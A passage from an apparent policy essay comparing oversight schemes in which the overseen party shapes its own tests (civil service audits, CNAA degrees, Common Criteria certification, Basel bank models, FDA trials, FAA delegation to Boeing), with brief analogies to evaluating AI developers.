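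Publicity and follow-up may still change behaviour. In *How Departments are doing on fair and open recruitment*, the Commission promised to audit the lower-rated organisations again in 2025–26. *From escape rooms to social media reels* (Markson, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commission gave its annual recruitment award to five bodies and, for the first time, required winners to have a "good" audit rating. Two of the winners, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and FCDO Services (which serves the Foreign Office), had been rated "needs improvement" in 2024–25. If the Commission applied its own rule, both had risen two grades in about a year, though award winners are an unusually favourable sample.

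Public bodies outside the civil service face a more tangible penalty. The Commission can accredit them if their recruitment policies broadly follow the Principles. Accreditation lets them advertise on the civil service jobs website and lets their staff apply for posts otherwise open only to civil servants. In 2024–25 the Commission removed three bodies from the accredited list because they could not produce adequate documents when their accreditation expired. It cannot penalise departments in this way because they are already part of the civil service.

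### The Council for National Academic Awards

In higher education, the Council for National Academic Awards (CNAA) tried for almost thirty years to hold institutions to one standard while they wrote their own examinations. The government created it under a royal charter in 1964. Until then, students at a British technical college who wanted a degree usually took the external examinations of the University of London. London set the syllabus and the papers, and the college taught to them. Under the CNAA, college departments could design, teach and examine their own courses, and the CNAA would award the degrees if it was satisfied with the standard. Its charter required its degrees to be comparable with those of universities. The polytechnics, large colleges that the government established from the late 1960s, became its main clients.

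A department that wanted to offer a degree sent the CNAA a detailed plan of the syllabus, teaching, assessment, staff and facilities. A panel of specialists from universities, other colleges and industry read the plan and usually visited to question the staff. The panel could approve the course, refuse it or attach conditions, which could leave approval unsettled for some time. When the CNAA assessed degree programmes at the Hong Kong Polytechnic, it warned the local funding committee that it could not always give a programme absolute clearance, and that its favourable reports would often depend on the polytechnic meeting conditions. Meeting them might take money that neither the CNAA nor the teaching department controlled.

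Approval commonly lasted five years, after which the department had to apply again and show how the course had run. Later the CNAA approved more courses indefinitely, subject to periodic progress reviews. Between reviews it relied on external examiners, academics from other institutions who checked the marking. The polytechnic proposed these examiners, the CNAA had to approve them, and the polytechnic's examination board needed their consent to recommend a student for a degree.

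Unlike the Civil Service Commissioners of 1855, the CNAA had some power over content. It could refuse a course that left out something important, though it did not write the courses itself, and its panel members knew what other institutions taught. It could enforce minimum content without a common paper. However, two departments could teach much the same course and still give the same essay different marks, and the CNAA would learn of it only if an external examiner happened to know both departments.

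A government committee under Norman Lindop reviewed the system in 1985. It found no general failure of standards in the polytechnics and colleges, but doubted that outside approval was the reason. It thought the best safeguard was teaching staff who criticised their own work, and that detailed supervision could weaken this habit by letting staff leave it to the CNAA to worry about standards. The committee recommended letting institutions that had shown they could be trusted approve their own courses.

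Lindop's argument is plausible for a polytechnic with twenty years of practice. But it gives little reason to think that degrees from different polytechnics were worth the same, since a department can criticise itself thoroughly by a standard that nobody else shares. In the mid-1990s the Higher Education Quality Council, which the universities had set up, investigated degree standards and doubted that external examiners alone could keep them comparable across so large and varied a system.

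In the late 1980s the CNAA began to accredit polytechnics. An accredited polytechnic could approve and review its own courses, while the CNAA still awarded the degrees and reviewed the institution as a whole. The Further and Higher Education Act 1992 abolished the CNAA and let the polytechnics become universities that awarded their own degrees. As in the civil service a year earlier, the outside body had moved from checking each case to checking how an organisation checked itself. Unlike the civil service departments, the former polytechnics also took over issuing the certificate, in their case the degree.

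### What an external examiner can change

Some colleges still teach courses that lead to another institution's degree. The Open University's *Handbook for Higher Technical Education Boost for FE (Validation)* contains rules on marking, moderation and external examiners for colleges that teach its awards. But most students now get their degree from the university that taught and examined them, and the external examiner is the only outsider who regularly sees their work.

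External examiners usually comment on draft papers, read a sample of marked work, attend the board that confirms results and write an annual report. The institution chooses them. Docklands Academy's *DAL Procedure 3.7 External Examiners* (2023) requires a small college to have at least one on its assessment committee, but the college itself applies the criteria meant to ensure their independence. City of Liverpool College's *HE External Expertise Policy* (2024) requires examiners to pass any letter from a student back to the institution, so students cannot appeal through them.

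An examiner who finds the marking too generous can ask the board to lower a whole set of marks or to have the work marked again. At most universities the examiner cannot change an individual student's mark based on a sample or rewrite the syllabus. If the university rejects the advice, the examiner can object in the annual report, write to the head of the university or resign.

External examiners also have little power over the classification algorithm, the university's rule for turning a student's marks into a class of degree. Suppose a first, the highest class, requires an average of 70, and a student has marks of 72, 72, 70, 66 and 60 in five equal modules. The average is 68, so the student gets an upper second. If the university decides to ignore each student's worst module, the average rises to 70 and the student gets a first. This can happen even when every mark is right and the examiner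 has agreed to all of them.

### Unexplained first-class degrees

The Office for Students (OfS), which regulates higher education in England, estimates how much of the rise in first-class degrees (firsts) it cannot explain. Its model uses 2010–11 rates to predict how many firsts a later year's graduates would have received, given their subjects and entry qualifications. In January 2026 the OfS published figures for 2023–24 in *Proportion of first class degrees falls for third consecutive year*. Universities had awarded firsts to 28.8% of graduates, compared with 15.8% in 2010–11, while the model predicted 17.7%. Changes in the student body accounted for 1.9 percentage points of the 13-point rise, and the other 11.1 were unexplained.

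Those 11.1 points are nearly 40% of all the firsts awarded. Times Higher Education's *Rise in firsts at some English providers ‘unexplained’, warns OfS* (2026) reported this as universities awarding about 40% more firsts than expected. That understates the gap, because the actual share of 28.8% is about 63% more than the expected 17.7%.

The unexplained share of firsts has been falling, from nearly six in ten in 2020–21, according to *Almost 6 in 10 first class degrees*, to about half the following year, according to Research Professional News. The peak came during the pandemic, when many universities adopted rules to prevent a disrupted term from lowering students' results, so part of the fall is probably due to a return to ordinary rules.

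The unexplained rise is not necessarily undeserved. The OfS accepts that better teaching, changes to marking or changes to algorithms could each have produced some of it, and its model cannot separate these causes. David Kernohan, deputy editor of the higher education website Wonkhe, mocks the treatment of 2010–11 as "the perfect year" and notes how few student characteristics the model takes into account. If universities were too strict in 2010–11, the model will count the correction as unexplained.

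In *Office for Students degree classification data* (2026), a reply to a Financial Times article on grade inflation, Durham University says its external examiners told it around 2010–11 that it could be awarding more firsts. If Durham acted on this advice, the outside check itself pushed grades up. Examiners who compare a department with their own may well have this effect, because they can find a department too strict as easily as too lenient. If lenient departments are more common, the examiners' advice will tend to raise grades overall. Durham has an obvious interest in this explanation, and it does not show how much of its increase followed from the advice.

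Universities as a group have been more willing to concede the point. When the OfS reported the first fall in first-class degrees in 2023, universities told BBC News in *Top degrees fall for the first time in a decade* that they were "committed to addressing unexplained increases". Each university still decides its own marking and degree algorithm, so universities control how those increases are addressed.

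Differences between universities may matter more to an employer than the national trend. Cambridge graduates of 2023–24 were 8.7 percentage points less likely to get a first than the 2010–11 sector average would predict for similar students, according to Varsity's *Report suggests Cambridge the hardest place to get a first*, even though Cambridge's own share of firsts had risen. The prediction doesn't draw on an independent test of what graduates know, so the gap could reflect stricter marking or worse teaching. Anyone who treats a first from Cambridge and a first from elsewhere as equivalent is making an untested assumption.

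The OfS uses these figures to decide where to focus, according to *Regulating student awards*. It has also begun to examine degree algorithms, with a report on how they can inflate results and what universities should consider before changing them. A writer at Wonkhe called this report the controversial part of the OfS's recent work, because people disagreed about how far it created new rules for calculating degrees.

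## Computer security certification, where the vendor writes the security claims

A company seeking a computer security certificate writes the claims that a laboratory tests its product against. This puts the company in a position closer to an AI developer's than that of civil service departments and universities, which chose the content of examinations that other people took.

The main international standard for these tests is the Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation. It combined the US Defense Department's "Orange Book" with European and Canadian standards in the 1990s so that vendors would not have to satisfy each country separately, according to Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007). By 2023, 31 countries recognised certificates issued under it, according to *Evaluating Commercial IT Products for National Security Systems* (2023) by the National Information Assurance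 Partnership (NIAP), which runs the American scheme. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology founded NIAP in 1997.

### How an evaluation works

The vendor first writes a Security Target, which sets out the exact version and configuration of the product, the conditions in which customers will use it, the threats it should resist and the security functions the vendor claims for it. The laboratory tests only what this document covers, even if the product customers receive includes much more.

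The vendor then hires a laboratory. In 2006 an American vendor could pick any of ten accredited laboratories and negotiate the price, according to *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by GAO, the office that audits federal programmes for Congress. The laboratory studies the vendor's documents and tests the product, and validators working for the national body review its findings. If they agree that the product meets its Security Target, the national body issues the certificate. The certificate means only that the product met the vendor's claims, and the committee that sets federal policy on national security systems warned buyers that a certified product is not necessarily secure.

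A vendor could change its claims after the laboratory found a problem, so it did not need to know its weak areas in advance. NIAP officials told GAO that evaluators found software flaws in nearly every product, and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. But a vendor could remove a flawed function from the evaluation instead of fixing it.

Under these rules, few vendors had to fail. In *Common Criteria*, Shostack cites a talk by Jean Schaffer, then NIAP's director, who said that every product evaluated up to then had been approved and that testing had removed exploitable flaws from 30% of them. Testing can be useful even if every product passes, because a vendor can keep correcting its product until it does. But a perfect pass rate doesn't help a buyer choose between certified products.

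It is hard to know how much good the scheme did. Fifteen of the 18 federal agencies that answered GAO's survey questions on the subject reported some benefit from buying evaluated products. NIAP had not collected data on the flaws laboratories found, because their confidentiality agreements with vendors made this difficult.

### Thorough checking of modest claims

Each traditional certificate carries an Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) from 1 to 7, which describes how thoroughly the evaluators checked the vendor's claims, not how ambitious those claims were. Suppose one vendor claims only that its product asks for a password, and a laboratory confirms this at EAL4. Another claims that its product withstands skilled attackers, and a laboratory confirms this at EAL2. The first certificate has the higher level, although the second vendor claimed far more.

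Vendors also chose their assurance level, and had little reason to choose a high one. Jackson (2007), in *The Common Criteria*, advised that a vendor probably wouldn't want a higher level than its competitors had, and that the cheapest level might do if its product was also cheaper than theirs. Of the 186 certified products that Route Fifty listed that year, 90 were at EAL2 and only five were above EAL4. Paying for a level above EAL4 also gained a vendor nothing abroad, because other countries were bound to recognise certificates only up to EAL4.

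### The Windows 2000 certificate

In October 2002 Microsoft got Windows 2000 certified at EAL4, with an additional requirement on how the company would correct flaws. The company's announcement, Microsoft (2002), quoted Richard Clarke, who chaired the president's board on protecting critical infrastructure. He called the certification "a great step forward" that gave customers more assurance.

The claims behind the certificate were narrow. Microsoft's *Windows 2000 Security Target* (2002) covered three editions of the system, with a particular service pack and one further patch, on eight models of Compaq and Dell computer. It left out e-mail services, web applications and firewall functions. It also assumed that:

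- every other system with which Windows communicated was under the same management and the same security rules;
- authorised users would cooperate "in a benign environment";
- administrators were competent, and neither careless nor hostile;
- the equipment and its connections were physically protected.

A computer connected to the open internet did not meet the first assumption, so the certificate did not apply to the way many customers used Windows.

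Microsoft took most of these assumptions from the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which the NSA had published in 1999. A Protection Profile sets common requirements for a class of products, in this case operating systems, and a vendor can base its Security Target on it. The NSA meant this one for well-managed organisations facing accidental or casual breaches, and warned against relying on it to stop determined, well-funded attackers.

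Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) helped write Microsoft's security claims by preparing the Security Target for Windows 2000. SAIC's laboratory then evaluated the product against those claims, according to NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), while validators from the Aerospace Corporation monitored its work. The evaluators ran all of Microsoft's automated tests on five configurations and added their own tests where they thought Microsoft's coverage was thin.

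NIAP also had to decide what the profile required. Read strictly, it called for both a filter to select records of user activity before the system stored them and a search to select them afterwards. Windows had only the search. Microsoft and the laboratory questioned the need for both, and NIAP ruled that either would do because the NSA's authors had meant to offer a choice. NIAP also accepted their argument that a requirement to test the underlying hardware did not apply, since the evaluation already included the hardware. Both rulings seem reasonable, and NIAP recorded them as precedents that other vendors could look up. But someone still has to interpret a shared text, and in both cases the laboratory that Microsoft was paying took Microsoft's side.

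### Shapiro's criticism

The best-known criticism of the certificate is *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* by Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University. Shapiro argued that Microsoft had spent millions of dollars to prove that Windows met an inadequate set of requirements. He translated the profile's assumptions into advice for users: don't connect the computer to the internet, don't run e-mail, and don't install software unless you completely trust whoever made it. In the mailing-list discussion *Windows 2000 declared secure*, Shapiro (2002) also objected to the profile's reference to a "moderate" level of risk. He called such wording a form of grade inflation, meant to keep vendors from thinking assurance was impossibly difficult.

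Shapiro was right about the assumptions, but wrong to say that evaluators at EAL4 did not have to examine the software at all. The edition of the Common Criteria then in force required them to study a sample of the source code, and SAIC's laboratory also tested the running system. Shapiro was developing a rival operating system, EROS, which he expected to reach EAL7, but he acknowledged that no more complete profile for operating systems existed and that commercial versions of Unix were no better.

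Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, replied that people often overstate what an assurance level indicates about a product's security. The reply is a fair defence of the standard, but it partly concedes Shapiro's point, because if readers regularly mistake the level for a measure of security, the vendor benefits from a claim it never had to make.

Windows 2000 had met a common minimum, and any other operating system certified against the same profile would have met it too. A buyer could have compared the two certificates but would have learned little from either about security against attacks from the internet.

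### Why NIAP made profiles compulsory

At the time of the Windows evaluation, a vendor needed a Security Target but did not have to use a profile. As a result, according to the industry discussion draft *Common Criteria* (2011), vendors used Security Targets to draw very specific boundaries around what laboratories should evaluate, which confused customers and weakened other countries' trust in the certificates. Government was partly to blame because it had not paid for enough profiles. Larsen, Burton and colleagues (2006), in *Review of the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP)*, found that tight budgets had kept NIAP from developing profiles for non-military uses.

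Vendors could also look for a lenient evaluator. Shapiro told Route Fifty that some were "walking down the street to a second evaluator" when the first would not give them what they wanted. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, said some foreign laboratories were making a fortune because they were easier than American ones. Neither man named a case, but mutual recognition does have this weakness, because it gives a certificate from the most lenient laboratory the same standing as one from the strictest.

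From October 2007, NIAP accepted a product for evaluation only if it complied with a US government profile or aimed for EAL4 or above. A vendor could still write its own claims if it accepted a more thorough check of them. NIAP ended this option in 2013 and has since required an approved profile, according to *NIAP certification vs EAL certification for security testing*, a page by the equipment maker Black Box.

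NIAP now requires "exact conformance", so a vendor cannot drop the profile's mandatory requirements or add claims from outside it. The testing laboratory atsec's *Understanding Policy Letter 12 core functionality* explains that NIAP has also restricted the choice of profile by requiring vendors to claim every profile that applies to a product's core functions. If a product can connect to wireless networks, for example, NIAP may ask why the vendor has not claimed the module for wireless clients.

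The change made evaluations more consistent, but in some cases less thorough. *NIAP's Targeted Assurance Protection Profiles*, by Corsec, a consultancy that helps vendors through certification, explains that NIAP wanted quick, inexpensive evaluations so that more vendors would take part and government buyers would have more choice. The new profiles replace the standard assurance levels with their own lists of checks. They often require less study of a product's internal design than EAL4 did, but more specific tests of the functions that matter for that type of product.

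Some evaluators were unhappy with the early results. Powell (2013), a deputy manager at a testing laboratory, complained in *The Gift of Guidelines* that NIAP's profiles seemed to come from isolated groups with no overall policy on assurance. Powell feared that assurance would end up meaning something different in each profile. If it did, a buyer could compare two certified firewalls but not a certified firewall with a certified phone.

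### Cost, delay and novel products

Vendors had complained about the cost for years. Paller said an evaluation would be acceptable if it cost $10,000 and took a few weeks, but a company asked to spend millions would do better to improve the product. Delay was as serious a problem. FCW's *GAO* (2006) reported that evaluations commonly took 10 to 18 months, although Helmut Kurth, who ran atsec's laboratory, said testing could take as little as two to four weeks. He recommended evaluating a product while the vendor was still developing it.

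Slow evaluations can make users less safe, because the certified version of a product may lack later security fixes. Ten of the 18 agencies in GAO's survey said products on the approved list were not the most current versions. When vendors updated a certified product, NIAP let them submit only the changes, but they still had to document those changes.

Wesley Higaki, who managed product certification at Symantec, blamed the Security Target for some of the delay. He told Route Fifty's *Symantec* (2007) that vendors had to produce it at the start, but that parts of it required knowing what the finished software would look like. Most companies were halfway through development before they knew enough to write it. Audrey Dale, NIAP's director at the time, was unwilling to move the evaluation earlier because she wanted laboratories to examine finished products.

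Collaborative profiles address several of these objections. Vendors, laboratories and government agencies write them together in an international technical community for each product class. A vendor then knows the requirements before designing a product, and can adapt a standard Security Target instead of writing one from scratch. Laboratories also get tests they can repeat on every product in the class. NIAP advertises the profile-based approach as faster, cheaper and more predictable, though its brochure gives no figures.

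Vendors also gain the influence over requirements that Higaki had asked for. A single vendor can no longer leave its own weak function out of the evaluation, but vendors as a group may prefer requirements that all of them can already meet. Governments can guard against this by refusing to endorse a weak profile, if their staff know the technology well enough to recognise one.

Novel products remain a problem because nobody can write a common profile until people broadly agree on what the product class is and what threatens it. If no profile exists, NIAP works with the vendor, the laboratory and the customer to decide how to proceed, according to Forum Systems' *EAL Certification is Dead*. Forum Systems had its own product, a gateway that controls traffic between programs, certified under the general profile for network devices. That profile mostly covers features a gateway shares with a router,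 such as secure administration and encrypted connections, and covers much less of the filtering that customers buy a gateway for.

The 2011 industry draft called on vendors and governments to publish mutually recognised profiles within six to eight months. Even that would probably be too slow for AI models, because they change so often.

### The schemes today

American vendors submit to evaluation largely because of a purchasing rule. Since July 2002, federal policy has required agencies to buy only evaluated commercial security products for national security systems, with some exceptions. The current version of the policy makes compliance with NIAP's requirements mandatory. NIAP cannot fine a vendor or ban a product from general sale, but a vendor that refuses evaluation can lose defence and intelligence customers. The rule does not apply to most other buyers. In the 2023 fiscal year, NIAP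 completed 77 evaluations, nearly half of them for network devices.

Other countries have moved part of the way. In 2014 the members of the recognition arrangement agreed that they would generally recognise new certificates above EAL2 only if these were based on a collaborative profile. Some national schemes go further and accept only products that conform to an approved profile, according to Keyfactor's *Common Criteria Evaluation*. The Common Criteria Users Forum's *Technical Communities Working Groups* lists international communities for application software, biometrics, databases and disk encryption, among others. These communities have to keep revising their work. For example, the network device community published a corrected version 3.0 of its profile in December 2023, according to Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events*.

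The European Union based a certification scheme, the EUCC, on the Common Criteria and has applied it since February 2025. Certificates are either "substantial" or "high", depending mainly on how capable an attacker the evaluators assume when they search for weaknesses. Private certification bodies can issue "substantial" certificates, but only a public authority or a body acting with its approval can issue "high" ones. The scheme is voluntary unless another law requires a certificate. After certification, the vendor must monitor its product for new vulnerabilities, and the certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

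European vendors can still write a Security Target without a profile for many products, although the most demanding evaluations are normally limited to products that have an approved profile or belong to a specialised field such as smart cards. The EU still leaves vendors more freedom than NIAP does. Two products can both have a Common Criteria certificate even though one vendor wrote its own claims and the other had to meet the same requirements as its competitors.

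### SOC 2 reports

Cloud companies more often reassure customers with a SOC 2 report, which follows a framework from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company describes its system and its controls, such as who may see customer data and how it removes former employees' access. It then pays an independent accountant to examine the description and the controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

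The accountant judges the controls against the institute's "common criteria", which cover security and apply to every SOC 2 examination. They are unrelated to the Common Criteria for products. The company decides whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or the accuracy of its processing. It also designs its own controls to meet each criterion. To keep unauthorised people out, one company might review its access list every month and another once a year. The criteria do not set a frequency, but the accountant can object that a yearly review is inadequate for the risks.

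A SOC 2 examination ends with an accountant's opinion, not a certificate from a national body. The opinion can be qualified, meaning the accountant found a significant failing in part of what the company claimed. A Type 2 report also lists the tests and any exceptions, so a customer may learn more from it than from a product certificate. But companies usually share the full report only in confidence, and a customer who sees only "SOC 2" on a website cannot tell which optional subjects the company left out or whether the opinion was favourable.

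## Bank capital models, drug trials and aircraft: regulators that rely on the firm's tests

A software company that refuses a security evaluation may lose government customers, but it can still sell to everyone else. Banks, drug companies and aircraft makers design many of their own safety tests, but they have less freedom to refuse outside review. A bank needs its supervisor's permission before it can use its own risk models to calculate how much capital it must hold. In the United States, a company cannot market a new drug or fly passengers in a new type of airliner until a federal agency approves the drug or aircraft.

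### How a bank's own estimates set its capital

A bank's capital is mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators set a minimum ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets by multiplying each loan by a risk weight, a percentage that is higher for riskier loans. A $100 million loan with a risk weight of 50% counts as $50 million, and at the international minimum of 8% the bank needs $4 million of capital against it.

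The Basel Committee, where central banks and bank supervisors agree on common rules, originally fixed the risk weights itself. Its Basel II rules of 2004 added an option called the internal ratings-based approach. In the simpler version, a bank estimates the probability that each borrower will default within a year, and the rules supply the other inputs. In the advanced version, the bank also estimates how much the borrower would owe at default and how much of that the bank would lose.

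The Committee kept control of the formula that turns these estimates into capital. For a $100 million company loan with a 1% chance of default, an expected loss of 45% after default and two and a half years to run, a bank needs about $7.4 million of capital. The formula estimates that about 14% of such borrowers would default in a year so bad that it comes once in a thousand years. It subtracts the 1% that the bank expects to default anyway, multiplies the remaining 13% by the 45% loss, and adds about a quarter for the length of the loan. The capital needed falls to about $5.6 million if the bank puts the chance of default at 0.5%, or to about $4.9 million if it keeps the 1% but lowers the expected loss to 30%.

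Supervisors had to approve a bank's rating system before the bank could use it for this purpose. The bank had to show that it had used broadly similar ratings in its own lending for at least three years, and it needed at least five years of data on defaults. The supervisor could also demand changes or later withdraw its approval.

Banks argue that models track risk better than fixed weights do. Under the fixed weights of Basel II, a company without a credit rating usually had a weight of 100%, whether it was thriving or close to failure, even though a bank that had lent to it for years knew more about its condition. Fixed weights also encourage a bank to choose the riskier loans within each category, because those loans earn more interest for the same capital. In a June 2026 letter to American regulators, the Bank Policy Institute (2026) and four other trade groups wrote that an approach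 based on internal models "can capture more individualized firm characteristics". The groups were asking for lower capital requirements, but they are right that internal models can use more information about each borrower.

### Thirty-two banks rate the same borrowers

Two banks can have different average risk weights because one makes safer loans or because one makes more optimistic estimates. To separate these explanations, the Basel Committee gave 32 large banks from 13 jurisdictions the same list of governments, banks and companies. Each bank reported its estimates for those it had lent to. The committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) then calculated how a bank's 10% capital ratio would change if it used the group's median risk weights instead of its own.

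The capital ratio stayed within one percentage point of 10% for 22 of the 32 banks, but moved by as much as two points in either direction for the outliers. A reported 10% could therefore have been roughly 8% or 12% by the group's median estimates. This difference matters because the legal minimum is 8%.

The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky they were, particularly about losses after default. For many governments, the middle half of the banks' loss estimates was 25 to 35 percentage points wide. Required capital rises in proportion to this estimate, so a bank that expects to lose 45% needs 2.25 times as much as one that expects to lose 20%, if they agree on everything else.

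Such gaps can have honest causes. Large governments and companies rarely default, so banks had few losses to learn from, and some told the Committee that they had relied on expert judgement or on data from smaller companies. The Committee warned that an outlier's estimates were not necessarily wrong. It also attributed up to three quarters of the overall variation in credit risk weights to real differences in the banks' assets. The exercise covered less than a tenth of the average bank's lending to companies, so the effect on whole banks is a rough estimate. The Basel Committee's earlier *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* described a similar exercise with 15 banks and hypothetical trading positions, and the spread was about the same.

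Comparing banks with one another cannot show whether all of them are too optimistic. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, by Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, used German loan records to show that borrowers defaulted more often than the banks' regulatory models had predicted, by about 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Banks also charged higher interest on loans assessed with these models than on loans under the fixed weights, which suggests that their loan officers recognised risk that the models understated.

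Between 2016 and 2021 the European Central Bank inspected capital models at 65 large banks and recorded more than 5,000 shortcomings, although supervisors had already approved all the models. It required corrections to many of them, which raised the banks' risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12% of the amount that the inspected models covered. The central bank could require these corrections because it kept its power over a model after approving it. But the inspections took about five years and needed large teams of specialists.

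### The output floor

At the peak of the 2007–09 financial crisis, many people had already "lost faith in banks' reported risk-weighted capital ratios", according to the Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2017), which completed the post-crisis reforms. The Committee let banks keep many of their models but limited how far those models could lower their capital requirements. A bank's total risk-weighted assets can be no lower than 72.5% of the total under the standardised approach, which uses fixed weights (BIS, *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms*).

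Suppose the standardised approach gives three banks risk-weighted assets of $100 billion each, while their models give different answers. With a minimum ratio of 8%, they need the following capital:

| | Model result | Amount after the floor | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | $80 billion | $80 billion | $6.4 billion |
| Bank B | $60 billion | $72.5 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Bank C | $50 billion | $72.5 billion | $5.8 billion |

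Bank C gains nothing from having a more favourable model than Bank B. This weakens the incentive to underestimate risk, but it also means that Bank C gets no reduction in required capital if its loans really are safer. It could replace some of them with riskier, higher-yielding loans without needing more capital.

The floor applies to the bank's total, not to each type of loan, so a very low estimate in one area can go uncorrected. If a bank's models put its mortgages at $15 billion and the standardised approach puts them at $50 billion, the bank can still meet the floor if its other loans come out at $57.5 billion or more.

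The Committee planned to introduce the floor from January 2022 and phase it in over five years, but governments have started later and proceeded at different speeds. The European Union started at 50% in January 2025 and plans to reach 72.5% in 2030. Britain scheduled its first step for January 2027. Canada began earlier but in 2025 halted its increases at 67.5%.

The United States has proposed going further than a floor. Its largest banks currently calculate their capital twice, once with fixed weights and once with their own models, and must meet the stricter result, according to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*. As with a floor of 100%, the models can raise a bank's requirement but never lower it. A March 2026 proposal would drop the second calculation. Banks could no longer use their own models for credit risk or operational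 risk (losses from fraud, lawsuits or failed systems), according to Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework*. They could still use models for market risk (losses from changes in the prices of what they trade), with no output floor.

Ending the use of these models does not make the overall requirement stricter. A 2023 plan to raise capital requirements, by up to 20% for the biggest banks, failed after opposition from Congress, the industry and some governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms To Capital Requirements* (2026). The new proposal would lower the largest banks' requirements by about 5%, as Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026) reports. The trade groups estimated a smaller reduction and wanted changes, but they urged regulators to finish the rule quickly. Banks may care more about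 how much capital they need than about who estimates their risk.

Michelle Bowman, who leads bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*).

### What a drug company must settle before a trial

A drug company usually designs and pays for the trials of its own drug. It writes a protocol specifying who can take part, what dose they get, what the drug is compared with and which outcomes count. In the United States, it must send the first protocol to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and wait 30 days before giving the drug to anyone. During that time, or at any point in the trial, the FDA can impose a clinical hold, which stops the trial from starting or continuing.

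The FDA can put a trial on hold to protect participants from unreasonable risk. In the later phases, which test whether a drug works, it can also stop a trial whose design is clearly inadequate to meet its stated objectives. But a trial can be well designed to answer a question of little use to patients. The FDA usually handles this by advising the sponsor, often at a meeting before the large final trials. The sponsor may ignore the advice, but then risks spending years on a trial that the FDA will not accept as grounds for approval.

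Since 1962, American law has required sponsors to provide "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies that a drug works. FDA reviewers receive the protocols and usually the data on individual patients, so they can repeat the sponsor's analysis or try another. If the evidence is not good enough, the FDA can refuse approval, and the sponsor cannot sell the drug without it.

The sponsor's choices still affect what approval means. A sponsor can often compare its drug with a placebo instead of the best existing drug. It may also measure a surrogate outcome, such as blood pressure, which researchers expect to predict what patients care about, such as avoiding a stroke. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2014) examined the trials behind new drugs that the FDA approved between 2005 and 2012. For about 45% of the approved uses, the main trials relied only on surrogate outcomes,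 and about 37% of the uses had a single main trial. Some diseases are too rare or progress too slowly for stronger trials. But two approved drugs for the same disease may have passed different tests, and a doctor often cannot tell from their approval which one works better.

### Special protocol assessment

A sponsor can reduce the risk that the FDA will reject its trial design by asking for a special protocol assessment, a procedure Congress wrote into law in 1997. The sponsor sends the FDA a full protocol and specific questions about the design, mainly for a large trial that will be the primary support for a claim that the drug works. The FDA aims to answer within 45 days. If the FDA and the sponsor agree on matters such as the main outcome, the number of patients and the analysis, they put the agreement in writing.

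The agreement covers the design of the trial and does not promise approval, since the drug may fail or turn out to be dangerous. The FDA can withdraw if a substantial scientific issue essential to judging safety or effectiveness emerges after the trial begins. The agreement can also lapse if the sponsor departs from the protocol.

The FDA used this exception in October 2013 to withdraw from an agreement with the drug company Amarin. The agreement covered a trial called ANCHOR, which tested whether Amarin's purified fish-oil drug, Vascepa, lowered triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, in patients already taking statins. The drug did lower them, but while the trial was under way, large studies of other drugs cast doubt on the assumption that lowering triglycerides in such patients would prevent heart attacks. After withdrawing from the agreement, the FDA refused to approve the wider use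 that Amarin wanted.

Amarin was already running a longer trial of more than 8,000 patients that counted heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease, among other events. In 2018 the company reported that the drug reduced these events by about 25% compared with a mineral-oil placebo, and the following year the FDA approved it for reducing such risks. Some researchers think the mineral oil harmed the comparison group and exaggerated the benefit. Even so, the second trial measured outcomes much closer to what patients needed to know. The FDA was right to ask for it, although Amarin could fairly complain that it had met the terms of the first agreement.

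### Outcomes that change after registration

A company that picks its main outcome after seeing the results can make a useless drug look effective. Suppose a trial measures ten unrelated outcomes, and each has a 5% chance of looking like a real effect by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If the company then reports that outcome as its main one from the start, readers will think the evidence is much stronger than it is.

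Public registration makes this easier to catch. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients if they want to publish it. A 2007 American law requires sponsors of most later-phase drug trials to list each trial's primary and secondary outcomes on a public website within 21 days of enrolling the first patient.

Many researchers nevertheless reported different outcomes from the ones they had registered. Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues (2009) examined 323 published trials from three fields of medicine and found that 147 were adequately registered. In 46 of those 147 (31%), the main outcome in the article differed from the registered one. The change favoured a statistically significant result in 19 of the 23 trials where they could assess its effect. Ben Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials as five leading journals published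 them, and sent correction letters about the 58 with unexplained discrepancies. The journals published only 23 of the letters.

Registration let these researchers discover the changes, but it did not give them the power to correct an article. The FDA is in a stronger position because it can compare the sponsor's results with the original protocol before deciding on approval. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) compared FDA reviews of trials of 12 antidepressants with the published articles. The FDA, which had the full record, considered 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive. To doctors who relied on journals, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, because companies had left most of the unfavourable trials unpublished and had presented others as successes.

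### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long allowed private individuals to do some of its certification work, because it has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner and manufacturers often know more about new designs. Under a system that began in 2005, it can delegate this work to a unit inside the manufacturer. Boeing has had such a unit since 2009. At the time of the 737 MAX inquiries, about 1,500 Boeing employees worked in it, and the FAA office that oversaw them had roughly 40 staff.

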